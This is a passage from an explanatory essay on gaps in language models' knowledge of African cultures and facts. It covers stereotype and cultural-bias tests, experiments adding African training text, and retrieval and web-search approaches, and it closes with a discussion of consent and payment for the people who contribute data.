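A model can also misrepresent people in ways that grading individual facts would not catch. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) distinguishes *erasure*, which leaves a group out, from *stereotyping*, which reduces it to a few generalisations.

Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025), in *AfriStereo*, tested for stereotyping with statements from Africans themselves. They asked 107 volunteers from Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal which stereotypes they knew about gender, age, profession, ethnicity and religion, and collected 1,163. They then paired each one with its opposite, such as "Igbo people are business-oriented" and "Igbo people are not business-oriented", and compared how probable a model found the two sentences:

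bias score = log P(stereotype) − log P(opposite)

The summary measure is the share of pairs in which the stereotype is more probable, so 0.5 means no preference. The researchers tested eleven open models, released between 2019 and 2024, with up to 7 billion parameters. Nine showed a statistically significant preference for stereotypes, with shares from 0.63 to 0.78. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the newest, had the highest share. The two without a significant preference were FinBERT, trained on financial text, and BioGPT, trained on medical text.

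Le Beux and colleagues conclude that newer models encode African stereotypes at least as strongly as older ones. The wording of the test pairs, each made up of a stereotype and its opposite, makes this less certain. Many opposites add "not" or use an unusual word such as "uncaring", and a language model usually assigns lower probability to longer sentences and rarer words, whoever the sentence is about. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the stereotype a higher probability in every pair about professions, which is hard to explain by prejudice alone.

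Comparing two groups would remove much of this problem. Suppose a model's bias score is 3.0 for "Igbo people are business-oriented" and 2.8 for the same pair of sentences about the Luo of Kenya. Only the difference of 0.2 is specific to the Igbo. The rest comes from the wording or from a general tendency to describe people favorably.

That tendency matters because some of the stereotypes are flattering. A model that assigns a higher probability to "Old people are intelligent" than to "Old people are unintelligent" counts as biased, though few people would want the reverse. The strongest effects were for age and profession, and many such stereotypes exist worldwide. Ethnic stereotypes, which are the most specific to Africa, showed up less consistently. The collection is still useful, because test writers elsewhere would be unlikely to think of a stereotype about the Serer of Senegal. But 68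 per cent of the volunteers were Nigerian, and the researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts, so rural people probably contributed little.

Researchers also have to distinguish knowledge of a stereotype from belief in it. "What do some Nigerians say about Igbo traders?" is a factual question, and a model that can't answer it lacks some knowledge of Nigerian life. But a model shouldn't present the stereotype as fact when asked "Are Igbo people obsessed with money?"

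*CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor likes to eat". The prompts covered eight topics and 110 countries and regions, with 100 completions for each combination. For African and Asian countries, the models often described food or clothing as "traditional", or explained a word in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". They did this much less for English-speaking and Nordic countries. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models treat some cultures as normal and others as foreign to the reader.

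For clothing, nearly all of GPT-4's completions for some groups of African and Asian countries were marked in this way. The count is loose because it includes any completion that names the culture, so "a Kenyan football shirt" would qualify. The grouping is also loose, with Ghana, Kenya and Zambia in an "African-Islamic" region and South Africa with the English-speaking countries.

A model may also use the word "traditional" because it lacks specific knowledge. "Traditional Algerian cuisine", for example, names no dish, unlike "couscous and Merguez sausages". When Li and colleagues counted what each model associated with a culture, they discarded phrases like the first because they contained nothing specific. A test writer could similarly count how many named dishes, songs or garments a model gives for Ghana and for Denmark, then ask local people how many are real and current.

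Models may also treat some people as more bound by custom than others. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave six models situations in which a local norm conflicted with someone's personal preference, such as wanting a separate portion when an Ethiopian host expects everyone to share a dish. The models allowed the preference more often in Western and Latin American settings, and followed the norm more often in Asian, Middle Eastern and North African ones. Most of the models were small, and the country changed their choices by only 7.8 per cent, though age and gender had far less effect. If the pattern holds, a user in Cairo would hear more about what custom requires, and a user in Chicago more about what they are free to do, even if both answers described the local norm correctly.

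### Recording disagreement

All these tests assume that someone can write down a culture's answer. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (Mwesigwa, 2025) disputes this. Softmax is the function that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities and strengthens the most likely options. Mwesigwa argues that models do something similar to culture by favouring common expressions over rare ones, and that evaluations often repeat the mistake. Culture depends on relationships and keeps changing, so a dataset that treats it as fixed risks stereotyping the people it describes. Mwesigwa therefore recommends that researchers begin by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?"

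Borah and colleagues found evidence for part of this objection in a study of people in five countries. Participants agreed with each other least when they judged situations in their own culture. Outsiders may share a simple picture of a country, while people who live there know the exceptions. If one local person writes a test, that person's view could become the only correct answer. A test written by outsiders could look more consistent because they all relied on the same stereotype.

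CAB-Igbo's guidelines required question writers to leave out regional variation that produced several valid answers, so its questions cover little of this variation and make Igbo culture look more uniform than it is.

Testing can still be useful despite this objection. A question about the order of sharing in a proverb can have a right answer even if families no longer follow that order, and a model that invents a meaning for the proverb is still wrong. Mwesigwa also agrees with the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu that all cultures have some things in common, since people could not otherwise understand each other. The task is then to find out where a general rule holds and where a local one replaces it.

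A test can check whether a model applies a custom only where it holds by changing the situation. Under Yorùbá custom, Ade has to greet an elder who enters the room, but he may not have to if he is a judge in court or on the phone with a customer. A test writer could ask Yorùbá people of different ages about each situation and record who answered, where they live, when they were asked and how their answers differed. If most of them say that the rule doesn't apply in court, a model that applies it there has learned the rule without its limits.

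Where people still disagree, a test can use the full distribution of their answers as the reference. In this invented example, each model was asked 100 times who should speak first at a family meeting in a particular town.

| Answer | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oldest man | 60% | 100% | 55% |
| The oldest person, man or woman | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| The host | 10% | 0% | 15% |

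Both models match the majority, so an ordinary test would score them equally. A simple measure of how well they match everyone takes the smaller of the two percentages in each row and adds them up:

Model A: 60 + 0 + 0 = 60 per cent

Model B: 55 + 30 + 10 = 95 per cent

Borah and colleagues found that real models behaved more like Model A. They could match the majority's choice but not the spread of people's answers or how uncertain people were. The best correlation with people was only 0.24.

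This kind of scoring needs many more respondents than most cultural tests have. If 60 per cent of 20 respondents give the same answer, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. With 100 respondents, it is still about 10. *BLEnD* aimed for five answers per question, which is enough to show that people disagree but not to estimate what share of them holds each view.

Matching the distribution also falls short of what a user needs. Model B would tell 15 users in 100 that the host speaks first, without mentioning that most of the town would disagree. A better answer is that the oldest man usually speaks first, but some families give the role to the oldest person of either sex, so a visitor should ask. A grader could give one point for the usual practice, one for a real exception and one for saying who follows it, and deduct one for any exception that nobody in the town recognises.

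## Checking whether more data or document search closes the gap

Developers can try to close a knowledge gap by training a model on more African text, or by giving it documents to consult when answering questions. Training on more text also helps test whether missing text caused the gap. Models do worse on facts that few documents mention, but those facts might be harder for some other reason. If adding text about Ghana raises a model's scores on questions about Ghana, but has little effect on matched questions about another country, then missing text was part of the problem.

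### Setting up the experiment

To test whether more African text closes the gap, researchers need three versions of the same model. They leave one unchanged, train one on African text, and train one on the same amount of unrelated text. They need the third because any further training changes a model, which may get better at the test format or forget things it had right. For Ghanaian inheritance law, Canadian statutes would be a good choice of unrelated text because their style is similar but their rules are different. All three versions then answer *held-out questions*, which researchers keep out of the training text. The African text must still contain the facts behind the Ghanaian questions so that the model can learn them.

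These results are invented:

| Added text | Ghanaian questions | Matched British questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% |
| Unrelated | 19% | 49% |
| African | 32% | 51% |

The gain specific to Ghana is

(32 − 19) − (51 − 49) = 11 points

If the British score had also risen by 13 points, the result would be zero, and the model would only have become better at answering questions in general.

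*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), a study of how models handle words such as "not", found that training on an equal amount of text without negation made models substantially worse. African text could likewise look useful just because it does less harm than the unrelated control text, so a researcher should also report the comparison with the untouched model.

Researchers can also remove one kind of text at a time from the training data. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) did this for Québec French. Without 15.4 million tokens of literary text, a model's score on regional expressions fell from 33.7 to 28.3 per cent, losing nearly all the benefit of the training. Removing twice as much Wikipedia text changed nothing. Researchers could do the same with African court judgments or farm bulletins and check which questions the model starts getting wrong.

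A result is harder to interpret when more data doesn't close the gap. In *AQL-Lite* (2026), training on a billion tokens of raw Arabic web text left a model's average score at about 66.8 per cent, while training on a billion tokens of carefully filtered text raised it by 3.5 points. If adding African text doesn't help, the text may be low in quality, or it may mention each fact too rarely for the model to learn it.

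Nobody appears to have published the full experiment for African facts. *MAPLE* (2026) runs part of it, training separate models on news from single continents, including Africa, with 41.9 billion tokens for each model. But its purpose is to test whether labelling articles with their origin helps. Owusu has outlined tests on African medicine and farming for models trained on Africa-Papers, and Afolabi and colleagues list adding statistical tables to the training data as a next step.

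### Did Lugha-Llama learn language or facts?

Most published fixes target African languages. In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) continued pre-training Llama 3.1 8B on 10 billion tokens. One version used only WURA, a cleaned collection of web text in 16 African languages plus English, French, Arabic and Portuguese. Two others replaced 40 per cent of that data with English text, one using educational pages and the other mathematics.

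The table gives scores on AfriMMLU, the translated exam. The averages for African languages are calculated from the published score for each language.

| Version | 11 African languages in the training text | 5 African languages not in it | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6% | 28.8% | 61.4% |
| WURA only | 35.4% | 28.2% | 65.4% |
| WURA and educational English | 36.6% | 29.4% | 66.6% |
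| WURA and mathematics | 35.3% | 27.7% | 65.8% |

The gains were almost entirely in languages that the model had trained on, so it probably got better at reading them. Even the best version could answer only about 15 per cent of the questions in those languages without guessing, up from 7 per cent. Like any translated exam, AfriMMLU can't show whether the model learned anything about Africa. Buzaaba and colleagues accept this and call for tests based on African knowledge.

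On AfriQA, a question-answering test in African languages, training on WURA alone raised the average from 20.1 to 34.2. The version also trained on mathematics did best, at 37.7, even though it had 40 per cent less WURA text, so facts picked up from African web pages can't explain the whole improvement.

Buzaaba and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in Swahili to separate the effect of the text's content from that of its language. They had GPT-4o translate a sample of the educational English text into Swahili, then trained new versions of the model on a billion tokens each.

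| Training text | Score on the exam in Swahili |
|---|---|
| Swahili web text | 41.0% |
| 60% Swahili web text, 40% educational English | 42.6% |
| 60% Swahili web text, 40% the same pages in Swahili | 46.0% |
| Only the translated educational pages | 43.8% |

Replacing ordinary Swahili pages with educational Swahili pages raised the score by up to 5 points. Buzaaba and colleagues conclude that the pages' educational content mattered more than whether they were in English. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The method would work well for African facts. A researcher could train one model on Ghanaian statutes in English and another on a Twi translation, then ask both about inheritance in both languages.

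### AfriqueQwen and the limits of African text

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, trained a newer set of models on about 26 billion tokens covering 20 African languages. The best of them, AfriqueQwen 14B, averaged 63.6 on seven tasks, compared with 40.3 for the original Qwen 3 14B. Its AfriMMLU score rose from 39.7 to 52.2 per cent.

When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on web text alone, most of it in African languages, the model's translation score rose from 52.5 to 65.8, but its AfriMMLU score fell from 48.2 to 46.7 per cent. Adding computer code, mathematics and machine-translated text brought the AfriMMLU score back up to 48.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model had lost some of its reasoning ability when trained on less varied text.

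They also ran something close to a proper causal test for languages. A small model trained on the first 20 languages averaged 32.0 on newly tested ones such as Ewe and Wolof, no better than before its African training. When they added text in 30 more languages, including the newly tested ones, that average rose to 48.6, while the average for the original 20 stayed at 58.3. Missing text was clearly a cause of the weak language skills.

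AfriqueQwen 14B's training may not have taught it much about Igbo customs. Its average in Igbo across the seven tasks rose from 32.9 to 61.0, but it explained very few of the customs in the Igbo test correctly. That test didn't include the original Qwen 3 14B, so the training may still have helped a little. AfriqueQwen also had no instruction tuning, which puts a model at a disadvantage when it has to write an explanation.

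### A few dozen exam questions

Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs is much cheaper than continued pre-training. In *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2025) had people translate Winogrande, a test of common sense, and three medical sections of MMLU into eight African languages. The translations, corrections and quality checks cost about $40,200. They added existing translations into Afrikaans, Zulu and Xhosa, then fine-tuned and tested more than 400 versions of Llama 3 70B.

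Scores rose by an average of 5.6 points in the language used for tuning and by 2.9 points in other languages. By far the largest gain, 17.4 points, came from tuning on the college medicine questions and testing on clinical knowledge. Tuning probably helped Llama use medical knowledge it already had, rather than adding much more. The college medicine section has only about 200 questions, and before tuning Llama already scored 82 per cent on clinical knowledge in English, compared with an average of 41 per cent in the African languages.

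Alhanai and colleagues found that training on the highest-quality third of their questions instead of the lowest-quality third raised scores by 5.4 points, while doubling the number of questions from 33 to 66 added only 2.3. GPT-4o judged quality by rating how useful each question would be for improving scores on a particular test, so quality here may partly mean similarity to that test.

The paper also reports a 3 per cent boost from cultural appropriateness, which comes from comparing test questions rather than changing the model. Native speakers marked which Winogrande questions would sound strange or disrespectful in their language, and the untuned GPT-4o scored 3.3 points higher on the unmarked questions than on the marked ones. Subtracting the difference between the same two groups in English leaves 3.0 points. This is a good reason to remove the marked questions from a test, but it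 doesn't show that cultural adjustment makes a model better.

### Looking up the answer

*Retrieval* leaves the model as it is and gives it documents along with the question. For the Ghanaian estate, it would work like this:

1. Software splits a collection of laws into short passages.
2. It indexes each passage by its words, by its meaning, or by both. To index by meaning, it converts the passage into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers.
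3. When someone asks about the estate, it ranks the passages by how well they match the question.
4. It gives the top few, ideally including section 5 of the intestacy law, to the model.
5. The model writes an answer from them.

Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, tested this on 7,929 questions about British public health guidance. Their best search combined the two rankings:

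score = 0.75 / (60 + rank by meaning) + 0.25 / (60 + rank by words)

A passage ranked first by meaning and tenth by words scores 0.0159, slightly more than the 0.0156 for a passage ranked fourth by both. This search put the right passage first 80 per cent of the time and in the top ten 99 per cent of the time.

With retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B got 99.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, and even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 95.6 per cent. The best model without retrieval, GPT-4.5, got 92.5 per cent. This is encouraging for a clinic that can only run a small model, although Llama 3.3 had written the questions and the collection contained the answer to every one.

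Open answers were less reliable. Even the best model kept to the relevant guidance in only 64 per cent of its answers, and its other answers added advice or claims that were not in the passage. Some of the additions may have come from other official guidance, since the judge compared each answer with only one passage. The judge also agreed poorly with human reviewers on whether answers were factually accurate, so the study doesn't show how many of the additions were wrong.

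### Where retrieval breaks down

African sources make several of these steps harder, and sometimes there is no document to find. In November 2026, Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed tested systems that look up companies in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Senegal and Mozambique, in *Attribute or Abstain*. Of 252 details about real companies, such as their city or website, the researchers confirmed that 198 were on a public page. Another 32 were apparently nowhere online, and the researchers could not determine whether the other 22 were.

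An outdated document may be worse than none, because the model can cite it accurately and still be wrong. Collections that include only the latest version of each law, such as Laws.Africa's, avoid some of these errors.

Language is another obstacle. *AfrIFact* tested search on health articles that existed in English and ten African languages. Scores fell by roughly 50 to 70 per cent when the software had to find the relevant article in every language instead of only the language of the query. Missing the Zulu version may not matter to someone who asks in Hausa, but a search that favours Hausa pages could also miss the only good article if it is in English.

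The software can also miss a relevant passage that is in the right language. In a test of picking the relevant sentences out of a single health article, where a perfect score is 1, the best score in English was 0.79 and the best average across the African languages was 0.41. Larger embedding models barely helped. For articles on culture and news, a simple word-matching method called BM25 had the best average across the African languages.

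Finally, a model can fail to use what the search found. *AfrIFact* reports that highlighting the relevant sentences often made little difference to whether models judged a claim correctly. It infers that the models relied on what they had learned in training, but that conclusion is too strong because they had the whole article with or without the highlighting. Fine-tuning did teach AfriqueQwen 14B to use the highlighted sentences. Its best tuned version judged 60 per cent of health claims correctly with the highlighting and 47 per cent without it.

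How the information is stored can matter as much as finding it. In the Ghanaian pesticide test, a structured database improved the advice more than document search did.

### Assistants that search the web

Many chatbots now search the web, so what they have stored matters less. A fertility rate is much easier to look up than to memorise, and a low score without search may be a poor guide to how well a chatbot answers when it can find the official table.

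Search works fairly well on some African questions. Gibba and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the top five web results for each question and told it to cite a page or leave the answer blank. It supplied 78 per cent of the company details that were available online and invented none for 24 fictitious companies. A more elaborate system, which planned its own searches, supplied none of the available details. It often turned a question about one company into a general search, and it listed 17 other businesses when asked about a fictitious Nigerian agricultural firm. The first author founded the company behind that system, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

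These figures depend on an AI judge, because the check against human graders failed. The test also had no version without search and no Western companies, so it can't show how much search helps or whether search narrows the gap with the West. *NaijaFacts* didn't test models with search. Running it with and without search would be an obvious next experiment.

For culture, search seems to help mostly with facts. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025), search raised scores on multiple-choice questions about national cultures, but people who judged the models' writing found that it showed no more familiarity with those cultures. Search also made the models more likely to choose stereotypes.

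Stored knowledge still affects what a search finds, because the model usually writes the query. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) describes how these systems turn a user's question into search queries. A model that hasn't learned about Ghana's intestacy law may search for "inheritance without a will" instead of the law's name, and get British or American pages. If the results include both the 1985 Law and an older page that applies English statutes, the model also needs some knowledge of which is in force.

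Tailoring a search to the user's location can help or mislead. *Location, Location, Generation* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) compared 31,200 answers and found that ChatGPT adds the location an app supplies to its searches, while Gemini follows the country of the user's internet connection. A Ghanaian in London who asks Gemini about her father's estate might therefore get mainly British sources.

Even people who search from their own country may get foreign sources. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, asked search engines and language models about 1,901 news events in nine countries. For local users, 41.3 per cent of the news that search engines returned was domestic, and the share for language models was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The study covers no African country, and a foreign newspaper can still be accurate. But a foreign source is much less likely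 to answer a question about a district planting calendar or a village custom.

### When to accept a repair

The same checks work for added training text and for search.

| Check | Accept the repair only if |
|---|---|
| Matched controls | African scores rise by more than scores on matched questions about another country |
| Open answers | The model writes more correct answers when it has no options to choose from |
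| Local graders | People who know the place and the field prefer the new answers without knowing which version wrote them |
| Fresh questions | The gain also appears on questions written after the repair |
| No losses elsewhere | Scores in English, on other countries and on safety stay about the same |

Training a model on new data often makes it worse at other things. Yu and colleagues' version of Llama 3.1 8B gained 14 points on African languages, but its English average fell from 68.1 to 60.6. A model could also apply a new rule too broadly, such as using Ghana's inheritance shares to answer questions about Nigeria. The test questions on other countries should therefore cover nearby African countries as well as Britain or the United States.

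Local graders need clear instructions. Gibba and colleagues' two annotators accepted claims that were true of the cited company even when the question was about a different one. This accounted for 18 of their 26 disagreements with the AI judge. A grader of legal answers could similarly accept an accurate description of the wrong country's law.

Tests of document search also need questions that the documents can't answer, like the ones about fictitious companies. Otherwise a system that always answers will look as good as one that detects when it has found no answer.

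### Consent and payment

Many of the missing facts belong to people who have never published them, such as healers, farmers and elders. Researchers who collect this knowledge should tell these people that companies may train models on it, because removing it from a trained model is very hard.

The annotators for *AfrIFact* signed contracts that stated their pay and the purpose of the data, and they could skip documents they found unsuitable without penalty. Alhanai and colleagues paid the freelancers who translated and checked Winogrande more than the average South African wage, which they put at $7.30, presumably per hour. Both projects mainly paid people to write, translate or check text. A healer who explains a remedy contributes something different, and an hourly rate may be a poor measure of its value.

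Tonja and colleagues released their picture questions about African life under an academic licence or CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets people copy and adapt the material if they give credit and don't use it commercially. A company that wanted to train a paid chatbot on the questions would need separate permission, so the people who made them could ask for payment. Alhanai and colleagues chose the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. That makes sense for translated exam questions that are meant for developers to use.

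Neither licence shows whether a community agreed to share a custom. One member may be happy to describe a burial rite that others consider private. Researchers should therefore get each contributor's consent and also ask who can speak for the community. Before collecting the material, they should agree whether it is for testing, training or both.
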